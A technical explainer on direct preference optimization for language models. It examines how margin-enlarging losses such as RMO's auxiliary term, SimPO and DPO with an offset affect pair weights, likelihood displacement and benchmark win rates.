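# Margin-enlarging losses in direct preference optimization, and whether they make preferred responses less likely

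## How DPO uses a margin, and what the margin leaves open

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a human or AI rater preferred one response in each pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly, with a loss borrowed from two-way classification. That loss depends on a margin, which measures how much training has increased the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's.

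Researchers have since proposed several ways to widen the margin more than DPO does, expecting that a model that separates good answers from bad ones more sharply will also write better answers. Critics reply that DPO already widens the margin too much on its training pairs, and that this can make the preferred responses less likely. This is possible because the margin is a difference between two terms, so it can grow while both of them fall.

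### Preference pairs and log-probabilities

Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Developers either sample the two responses from the model they are about to train or take them from an existing collection. The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi$.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

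$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

Such products are tiny, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of about −100 nats. A change of one nat multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities because they contain more tokens.

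The raw margin of a pair is the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus its log-probability of the rejected response, $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$. When the margin is positive, the policy is more likely to generate the chosen response than the rejected one.

### From preferences to the loss

DPO takes its account of the raters from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a single number, its reward $r(x, y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

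$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

When the two responses have equal rewards, raters split evenly between them. With a gap of 1, 73% of raters prefer the response with the higher reward, and with a gap of 5, 99.3% do. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these percentages.

The second ingredient is the objective that RLHF maximizes, which combines reward with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy itself generates:

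$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on text similar to the reward model's training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

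$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, however, and so it cancels out of the reward gap. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry model, and maximizing the probability of the choices that raters actually made, yields the DPO loss. For one pair it is

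$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m),$$

$$m = \big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\big],$$

and training minimizes the average over all pairs. The quantity $m$ is the relative margin: the policy's raw margin minus the reference model's. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, use this arrangement of the terms to analyze the method, because the second bracket never changes during training. All that DPO can do to lower the loss on a pair is to raise the policy's raw margin.

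The two margins can differ in sign. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 nats, a policy with a relative margin of 15 nats has made good progress by DPO's measure but still favors the rejected response by 5 nats.

### What beta and the reference model do

DPO measures each pair's margin relative to the reference model. The policy starts as a copy of that model, so every pair begins with a relative margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.693, however well the starting model ranked that pair.

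In the original objective, the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the loss, it converts the relative margin, measured in nats, into a reward gap. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts. To reach a reward gap of 5, a pair needs a relative margin of 50 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 10 nats when it is 0.5. A smaller $\beta$ therefore allows, and in effect requires, larger movements away from the reference before the loss flattens out.

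This restraint is looser than the KL penalty from which it derives. The KL divergence averages over all the responses the policy could generate, whereas the DPO loss uses the reference model only on the two responses in each pair. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied the family of offline losses, which learn from a fixed dataset without sampling new text from the policy. They found that the regularization these losses enforce on the dataset generally differs from the KL penalty.

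### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss shows how strongly each pair pulls on the model:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, is the pair's weight. It is largest for pairs on which the policy has moved the wrong way since the start of training, and it shrinks as the relative margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.05 at a relative margin of 0, about 0.027 at 10 nats, 0.012 at 20 and 0.00067 at 50, which is about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. Each further 10 nats divides the weight by roughly 2.7.

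Rafailov and colleagues thought this weighting important. They also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weighting. On summarization it produced largely meaningless text, including summaries that just repeated the word "when". They attributed the failure to minimizing the likelihood of rejected responses without constraint.

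DPO's weight, $\sigma(-\beta m) = 1/(1 + e^{\beta m})$, shrinks as the margin $m$ grows but is positive for every finite margin, so no finite margin minimizes the loss. Tang and colleagues compare this with ordinary logistic regression on perfectly separable classes, which keeps pushing its predictions toward infinity after it has found a separating boundary. In DPO, a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin keeps contributing a gradient in the same direction, though an ever weaker one, for as long as training lasts.

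### Two endings with the same loss

Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −100 nats under both the policy and the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training could end in either of these ways.

| | Start | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response (nats) | −100 | −90 | −130 |
| Rejected response (nats) | −100 | −140 | −180 |
| Raw margin | 0 | 50 | 50 |
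| Relative margin | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Pair weight | 0.05 | 0.00067 | 0.00067 |

The policy has become about 22,000 times more likely to produce the chosen response in the first ending and about ten trillion times less likely in the second. The loss is exactly the same in both, and so is the pair's weight in any further training. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities does not change the relative margin, so a falling loss is no evidence that the chosen response has become more likely.

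The relative margin is again 50 if the chosen response stays at −100 and the rejected response falls to −150. Cho and colleagues' main criticism is that DPO can minimize its loss by sending the rejected response's probability to zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. They map the loss for a pair of responses to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is lowest along the whole edge of the map where the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

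A DPO update that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen response, because the same network computes both. This can happen even though the gradient contains a term that raises the probability of the chosen response.

The ambiguity arises because the data cover so little of the possible text. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a prompt has exactly three possible responses and the data compare only the first two. A loss of this type constrains only the ratio between those two responses' probabilities. If the best ratio is four to one, the policies (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.08, 0.02, 0.9) are all equally good, though the last gives nine tenths of its probability to a response that no rater saw. For their own loss, they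 prove that the ambiguity disappears when the comparisons cover every response the policy can give, because the probabilities must sum to one. A preference dataset typically compares only two of the enormous number of responses a language model can give to a prompt.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) applies the same argument to the reference model's role. DPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities from moving too far from the reference model's ratio, but it does not keep either probability near its reference value. The intended KL penalty fails as well, because there are too few constraints to determine a single best policy.

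### Likelihood displacement

The second ending in the table is a case of likelihood displacement, a term from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it over a whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Displacement has occurred if training lowered the preference loss and yet the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower than before:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x).$$

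The same comparison for a single pair defines displacement on that pair. Researchers had observed the phenomenon before it had this name. Razin and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 in which the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses fell together.

A model's probabilities over all responses sum to one, so any probability that both responses lose must go to other text. For a long response, the amount lost by that exact string is negligible, since a log-probability of −100 nats is already a probability of about $10^{-44}$. The shift is easier to see in individual tokens. If the chosen response has 100 tokens, a fall from −100 to −130 nats lowers the typical token's probability from about 0.37 to about 0.27, and other tokens gain the difference. The policy is then more likely to depart from the chosen response's wording at each step, and the pair does not specify what it writes instead.

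Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it. They call it catastrophic when those responses are substantially worse, such as ones with the opposite meaning. The loss on the pair doesn't distinguish these cases either, since it contains no term for any third response.

### Three ways to ask for a wider margin

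The simplest way to widen the margin further is to leave DPO's loss alone and add a second one that falls as the margin grows, an auxiliary margin term. Reward Margin Optimization, which Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, proposed, includes a term of this kind:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\tilde{\delta} - \delta}{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the pair's margin under the policy alone, $\tilde{\delta}$ is the median margin over all pairs, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The added term does not use the reference model.

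Another way is to put an offset inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m - \gamma).$$

The offset $\gamma$ is a target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, set it for each pair according to how much better the chosen response is. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use one constant for all pairs and replace DPO's rewards with average log-probabilities per token, which need no reference model. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) covers both with a single formula that subtracts the rejected response's reward and the target margin from the chosen response's reward.

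An offset $\gamma$ shifts the DPO loss curve to the right. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, a pair must reach a relative margin of 10 nats before its loss falls to 0.693, the starting loss in plain DPO. The pair's gradient weight starts at 0.073 instead of 0.05, and at 50 nats it is still 0.0018, nearly three times DPO's figure. As in DPO, the weight never reaches zero, so the loss still favors a larger margin after the pair reaches the 10-nat target.

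A loss of a different shape can make it one. Identity preference optimization (IPO), the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, squares the distance between the relative margin and a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

The parameter $\tau$ replaces $\beta$, and setting it to 0.1 puts the target at 5 nats. If the margin exceeds the target, the loss rises again, which pushes the margin back down. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta m)$, which Tang and colleagues identify with an earlier method called SLiC, falls linearly as the margin grows, then stays at zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches zero at 10 nats and stops increasing the margin. Such a loss can lead to a larger or smaller margin than DPO, depending on where the target lies and how long DPO would have trained.

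None of these changes removes the ambiguity in the table above. The auxiliary term, the offset, and the squared and hinge losses all contain the two log-probabilities only as a difference, so under each of them the loss is the same whether the log-probabilities end at −90 and −140 or at −130 and −180. The same holds for SimPO's per-token averages when the two responses are equally long. Distinguishing the two outcomes requires a term that depends on the chosen response's own probability, such as the one in the original version of SLiC.

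### The dispute

Some researchers want wider margins because they think DPO separates responses too weakly. Ru and colleagues point to the many pairs whose margins are small or ambiguous, and argue that enlarging them makes the model better at telling good responses from bad. Meng and colleagues argue from classifiers, where the margin between classes is known to affect how well a model handles new cases. Others worry about over-fitting. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a few comparisons can easily all favor one response even if only, say, 80% of raters prefer it. DPO then treats the preference as certain and pushes the margin up without limit. Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, therefore use margins to weaken the updates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Cho and colleagues worry mainly that the margin may grow because the rejected response becomes less likely,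 while the chosen response's probability stagnates or falls.

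## A separate loss term that widens the margin: Reward Margin Optimization

Reward Margin Optimization (RMO), which Ru and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps the DPO loss and changes the training around it in three ways. It filters doubtful pairs out of the data, sorts the remaining pairs into batches, and adds an auxiliary loss term that widens the margin between chosen and rejected responses. Of these changes, only the auxiliary term directly trains the model to widen the margin. Ru and colleagues trained models with and without it, so their results give some idea of the effect of a wider margin on its own.

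### The term and its gradient

The term that RMO adds to the DPO loss for each pair is

$$\lambda\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\tilde{\delta} - \delta}{\alpha}\right).$$

It is close to $\lambda$ for a pair whose margin $\delta$ is far below the median $\tilde{\delta}$, $\lambda/2$ at the median, and close to zero far above it. Ru and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 125 for DPO and 5 for SimPO, and tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 3. They take the median from a proxy model, a copy they first train on the whole dataset, so $\tilde{\delta}$ stays fixed while the final model trains.

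They define $\delta$ as the raw margin in their batching algorithm and reuse the symbol in the added term without redefining it, so the term apparently ignores the reference model. The size of $\alpha$ fits this reading, because raw margins in their training data have a standard deviation of about 140 nats, and a scale of 125 suits numbers of that size.

Since the reference model is frozen, every nat that the policy adds to the raw margin also goes into the relative margin, which makes the term easy to compare with DPO. With $u = (\tilde{\delta} - \delta)/\alpha$, its gradient is

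$$-\,\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

The same bracketed expression appears in DPO's gradient, so on any single pair the added term pushes the policy in exactly DPO's direction and only increases the pair's weight. It has no separate component that raises the chosen response's probability. If a DPO update on a pair lowers that probability, the added term makes the update larger.

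The extra weight is largest for pairs whose raw margin is at the median, where the sigmoid is steepest, and it falls off equally on both sides. A pair 125 nats below the median gets the same extra weight as a pair 125 nats above it, about four fifths of what a pair at the median gets. Ru and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on pairs below the median, and the loss is higher for those pairs, but the weight depends on the slope of the loss rather than its value.

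### How hard the term pushes

Ru and colleagues do not compare the term's strength with DPO's, but we can do so from the two formulas. With $\lambda = 2$, the setting in their main DPO experiments, and $\alpha = 125$, the term's weight is at most $2/(4 \times 125) = 0.004$ per nat of margin. The table, which assumes $\beta = 0.1$, compares this with DPO's weight for a pair that starts at the median.

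| Relative margin (nats) | DPO's weight | Added term's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0040 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0040 |
| 32 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| 50 | 0.00067 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.0000045 | 0.0034 |

At the start, DPO pushes more than 12 times as hard as the term. The two are equal near 32 nats, and at 50 nats the term is nearly six times stronger. At 100 nats, DPO has practically stopped pushing, while the term retains 85% of its initial strength. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the two would already be equal at about 10 nats. The term matters mainly late in training, on pairs that DPO has already pulled far apart. To limit over-fitting, one would want less pressure on those pairs.

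How much the term contributes in practice depends on how many pairs pass the crossover point. Ru and colleagues plot the margins of trained models on a scale from −20 to 30 without giving the unit. The range is much too narrow for raw margins with a standard deviation of 140 nats. If the plot shows relative margins in nats, almost no pair passed the crossover point, and DPO had the stronger effect on nearly all pairs. If it shows reward gaps, which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 are one tenth of the relative margins, the scale covers −200 to 300 nats, and the term could have had the stronger effect on many pairs.

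### The filter and the batches

The filter compares each pair's margin under the starting model with its margin under the proxy model. It removes pairs whose margin was negative at first and became more negative after training, since a model that moves away from a label while training on it may be reacting to a wrong label. It then thins out pairs whose proxy margin is still small, keeping each with probability

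$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{|\delta_{\text{proxy}}| - \tau}{\gamma}\right)\right].$$

As printed, this formula does the reverse of what Ru and colleagues describe. It keeps nearly all the pairs with small margins and discards those with large ones. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because they report that a threshold of $\tau = 14$ removed about 6% of the data. That figure is plausible if the filter drops pairs whose margins are within 14 nats of zero, but impossible if it drops the rest.

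To form batches, Ru and colleagues sort all pairs by raw margin and assign them to batches in turn, so that every batch covers the whole range. They then try random swaps between batches and keep those that increase the variance within batches. Random batches already contain most of the variance in the data, and the procedure adds only 7% to 8%. It still raised the length-controlled win rate of plain DPO by 3.1 percentage points on average over four models. The filter alone, with random batches, raised it by 2.8 points. Both gains are larger than the auxiliary term's, and neither the filter nor the sorting changes the loss.

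### What the term adds on its own

Ru and colleagues sampled 10,000 dialogues from Anthropic HH, a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. They used a fifth for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for preference training. The four models were small, with 1 and 3 billion parameters for Llama-3.2-Instruct and 1.4 and 2.8 billion for Pythia.

Ru and colleagues evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well models follow instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes the test, which has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge model compares two answers and outputs a probability of preferring the evaluated model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The evaluated model is usually compared with GPT-4 Turbo, but Ru and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and compared each trained model with the original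 model before preference training. A win rate of 50% therefore means no measured improvement. Plain DPO with random batches had a length-controlled win rate of 50.0% on the larger Llama model, 54.0% on the smaller one, and 55.8% and 57.1% on the Pythia models.

They trained each model with every combination of filter, batching and auxiliary term, so each model provides four comparisons with and without the term. The table gives the change in percentage points from adding the term to an otherwise identical setup, with the length-controlled win rate first and the raw win rate second.

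| Setup without the term | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 1.0 / 1.4 | 2.3 / −0.2 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 1.7 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 1.1 |
| Diversified batches | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 2.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.9 |
| Random batches and filter | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 1.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 1.0 |
| Diversified batches and filter | 3.4 / 3.5 | 1.1 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 1.4 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 1.6 / 1.8 |

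The gains are small, but all 16 length-controlled differences and 15 of the 16 raw ones are positive. This is some evidence of a real effect, though weaker than 16 independent experiments would give, because the comparisons share four models, one set of prompts and one judge.

Ru and colleagues report an error of about 1.75 points for each raw win rate, and only three of the 16 raw gains exceed it. A test with 805 prompts gives an error of that size when the win rate is near 50%, so the reported error covers variation from the choice of prompts but not variation between training runs. They report much smaller errors for the length-controlled rates, between 0.12 and 0.45 points, and don't explain in the main text why the same prompts give so much more precision.

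They also used $\lambda = 2$ for every model in this comparison, the value that scored best on the same benchmark when they varied $\lambda$ on the smaller Llama model. This may slightly inflate that model's results.

Ru and colleagues report a larger gain from the term, 3.78%, but they get it by comparing diversified batches with the term to random batches without it, averaging the two kinds of win rate. About 2.8 of those points come from the batching and 1.0 from the term. They also report that RMO as a whole improves the length-controlled win rate by 3.4% and the raw win rate by 5.2%, but in their results 3.4 points is the average gain with random batches and 5.2 points is the average gain with diversified ones.

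The term contributes about as much with SimPO as it does with DPO. Ru and colleagues tested this on the larger Llama model with Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated the responses. On Anthropic HH, the term raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 points and the raw win rate by 0.7. On UltraFeedback, it raised them by 1.2 and 1.0 points. In these tests, they added the term only to runs that already had the filter and the diversified batches.

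### Margins keep rising after the win rate peaks

Ru and colleagues compared $\lambda$ values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the smaller Llama model. Each increase shifted the distribution of margins toward larger values. Preference accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model scores the chosen response higher, also rose, within a range of roughly 73.5% to 75%. Both win rates peaked at $\lambda = 2$ and were lower at 3, so a developer who chose $\lambda$ by margins or preference accuracy would have picked 3 and ended up with lower win rates.

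Ru and colleagues suggest that a very large auxiliary term may overshadow the DPO loss. But by the calculation above, the term's weight with $\lambda = 3$ is at most 0.006, still less than an eighth of DPO's weight at the start, and it exceeds DPO's weight at about 27 nats instead of 32. If overshadowing explains the drop, it must happen late in training or on pairs with very wide margins.

Another possibility is over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on its training objective while its answers get worse. *RePO* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a loss that stops training on a pair once its margin passes a threshold. As the threshold was raised through six values, margins grew, and GPT-4 rated the answers better at first and then worse. This happened with both an 8B Llama model and a 9B Gemma model. SimPO's win rate also rises and then falls as its target margin grows.

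The sweep by Ru and colleagues is weak evidence for either explanation. It covers one model and four settings, and the drop at $\lambda = 3$ might be the same kind of noise that affects the other win rates. The sweep does show that the term widened the margins as intended, and that the last increase in $\lambda$ widened them further without raising the win rate.

### Does reward variance matter in DPO?

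Ru and colleagues justify the term with a result about reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy produces only the two responses in a pair, each with probability one half. The variance of the reward is then

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)^2,$$

so a wider reward margin means a higher variance. They cite work showing that reward models need high variance to be good teachers. Since DPO's policy also serves as its reward model, they conclude that DPO should benefit from wider margins too.

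The cited result comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), who studied the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* In this stage, the policy gradient algorithm makes responses more likely if the reward model scores them highly. If the reward model gives almost the same score to everything the policy tends to write, the algorithm gets very little signal about which responses to make more likely. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Dividing the variance by eight thus doubles this lower bound. The bound holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses.

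Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models that differed in accuracy and variance, using another reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. After one pass through the data, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in the stand-in's reward was 0.83. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses similar rewards, and the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate ones.

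DPO has no such stage, and its gradient does not vanish when the implicit rewards are close together. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, and so is the variance, yet DPO weights each pair more heavily than it will once the margin begins to grow. DPO therefore doesn't need reward variance to start learning, as policy-gradient training does, and the variance develops as the model learns. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes this starting point in a study of a method that repeatedly applies the DPO loss. At the first update of each round, every pair has the same weight, no matter how much better the chosen response is.

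The two-response calculation also uses a different distribution from the theorem. Razin and colleagues define reward variance over the responses that the policy is likely to produce. The responses in Anthropic HH come from other models, and the policy may have almost no chance of writing either response in a pair. A wide margin between two such responses adds almost nothing to the variance in the theorem. The difference showed up in Razin and colleagues' own reward models. One trained entirely on pairs sampled from the policy had a variance of 0.63, and one trained entirely on pairs from an existing dataset had 0.31, with all rewards put on the same scale.

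Another difficulty is that doubling every reward quadruples the variance but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards did not change the pattern of results. In DPO, an implicit reward is a log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ after training doubles all the model's reward margins without changing any of its probabilities.

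Razin and colleagues do suggest encouraging larger margins when training a reward model, as a possible way to raise the variance. This supports RMO for a developer who trains a model with DPO and then uses it as the reward model for reinforcement learning, though Ru and colleagues did not test that use. Razin and colleagues leave open which properties of a reward model matter for methods that learn directly from pairs, such as DPO. They point out that the answer varies between methods. For example, if a system generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, a reward model that ranks perfectly is optimal whatever its variance.

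### From telling responses apart to writing better ones

Even without the theorem, RMO might help if learning to tell responses apart more clearly also made a model write better ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that it does not guarantee this. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with the DPO loss on descriptions of graphs. The chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to its start, and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that did not form one. The model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly on new graphs, but it never produced a correct cycle when asked, even for graphs from its training data.

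They also prove that this can happen in general. A model can give every correct response a reward at least $\Delta$ higher than every incorrect one while its total probability of answering correctly grows by at most a factor of $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. With a reward margin of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the model initially had one chance in a trillion of writing a correct answer, its chance after training could still be at most about 1 in 45 million.

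In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained several models to prefer agreement. The models ranked the original responses perfectly. They ranked paraphrases with the same meaning correctly only about 2% of the time. Training had widened the margin between the original wordings but reversed the preference for nearly all the paraphrases. A conventional reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the response, ranked the paraphrases perfectly.

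Neither experiment included an auxiliary margin term, and ranking graph routes is very different from answering everyday requests. Still, the experiments show that wider margins or higher preference accuracy do not always mean better answers, so the evidence that RMO improves answers has to come from the win rates.

### A similar term for noisy labels

The term may also help by limiting the influence of wrong labels, which is unrelated to reward variance. Some of the pairs that DPO weights most heavily are mislabeled. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already combined DPO with a sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, to protect training from such labels. The slope of the sigmoid loss approaches zero when the policy's implicit rewards strongly contradict a label, so a wrong label of this kind contributes little to that loss's gradient.

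Liang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with UltraFeedback. Compared with DPO, the combined loss gave a win rate 1.4 points lower with the original labels, 1.4 points higher with 20% of the labels flipped at random, and 3.7 points higher with 40% flipped. Human preference data contain many doubtful labels, so a similar effect could in principle explain some of RMO's gains.

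This is unlikely because the two losses weight DPO differently. In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues reduce the DPO part of the loss to about a quarter of its usual strength and multiply the sigmoid part by about 3.5, so the sigmoid part dominates. Ru and colleagues leave DPO at full strength. A mislabeled pair with a large negative reward margin therefore still gets nearly the maximum DPO weight of 0.1, and the added term can only increase that weight, by up to 0.004. RMO's protection against wrong labels comes from its filter.

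The sigmoid shape also has a drawback related to over-fitting. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one response, and the data contain votes in that proportion. DPO's best policy reproduces that 80% preference rate. Liang and colleagues prove that the sigmoid loss alone is lowest when the policy treats the majority's preference as certain, however narrow the majority. This makes the loss insensitive to flipped labels, but it also means that the loss favors an unlimited margin on pairs where raters really do disagree. The RMO term has the same shape, so it also increases the best margin.

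Ru and colleagues report margins, preference accuracy and win rates, but not the log-probabilities of the chosen responses before or after training. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether the margins widened because the chosen responses became more likely or because both responses became less likely by different amounts. Comparing those log-probabilities at $\lambda = 0$, 2 and 3 would show whether the term causes likelihood displacement, and whether that displacement accompanies the fall in win rate at $\lambda = 3$.

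## A fixed target margin inside the loss: SimPO and DPO with an offset

SimPO sets a fixed target in the loss itself to widen the margin. Meng and colleagues trained models with several targets and measured how likely the chosen responses were under each model. As the target rose, the chosen responses became less likely, while the win rate first rose and then fell. Ru and colleagues did not report the likelihood of chosen responses for RMO. DPO with an offset, also from 2024, uses a target that depends on how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one.

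### SimPO's reward and loss

SimPO's reward is the average log-probability of a response's tokens, multiplied by a constant $\beta$:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

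Meng and colleagues left out the reference model because the trained model doesn't use it to generate text. They found that DPO's reward often ranks responses differently from the probabilities used in generation. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by DPO's reward, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by roughly 20% and peak GPU memory by about 10%.

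The SimPO paper reports that a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally work well, although its tuned values of $\gamma$ range from 0.3 to 1.6. Dividing $\gamma$ by $\beta$ converts the target into nats per token. The highest tuned target, 1.6 with a $\beta$ of 2.0, is 0.8 nats per token, so a typical token of the chosen response should be about 2.2 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. The lowest, 0.3 with a $\beta$ of 2.5, is 0.12 nats per token, so the chosen response's typical token should be about 13% more likely.

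If both responses have 200 tokens, a target of 0.8 nats per token is a raw margin of 160 nats. With a $\beta$ of 2, SimPO multiplies the raw margin by 2/200, or 0.01, which is a tenth of DPO's usual 0.1. SimPO's gradient therefore starts smaller than DPO's, but the raw margin must grow by ten times as many nats for it to fade.

### How an offset changes a pair's weight

In both SimPO and DPO with an offset, the gradient for a pair contains the factor $\sigma(\gamma - z)$, where $z$ is the reward gap. This gap is $\beta$ times the relative margin in DPO and $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities in SimPO. Plain DPO has the same factor with $\gamma = 0$.

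For a pair that has reached a reward gap of 2, the factor is $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ without an offset and $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ with an offset of 1, so the offset more than doubles the pair's gradient. The table gives the factor for other gaps.

| Reward gap | No offset | Offset of 1 | Offset of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.27 |
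| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0067 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.00091 | 0.0067 |

An offset of $\gamma$ delays the decay by $\gamma$ units of reward gap without changing its rate. It hardly affects pairs the model badly misranks, since their factor is already near its maximum of 1. For pairs the model already separates well, it multiplies the factor by almost $e^\gamma$, which is 2.7 for an offset of 1 and 20 for an offset of 3. The offset therefore adds weight mostly to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

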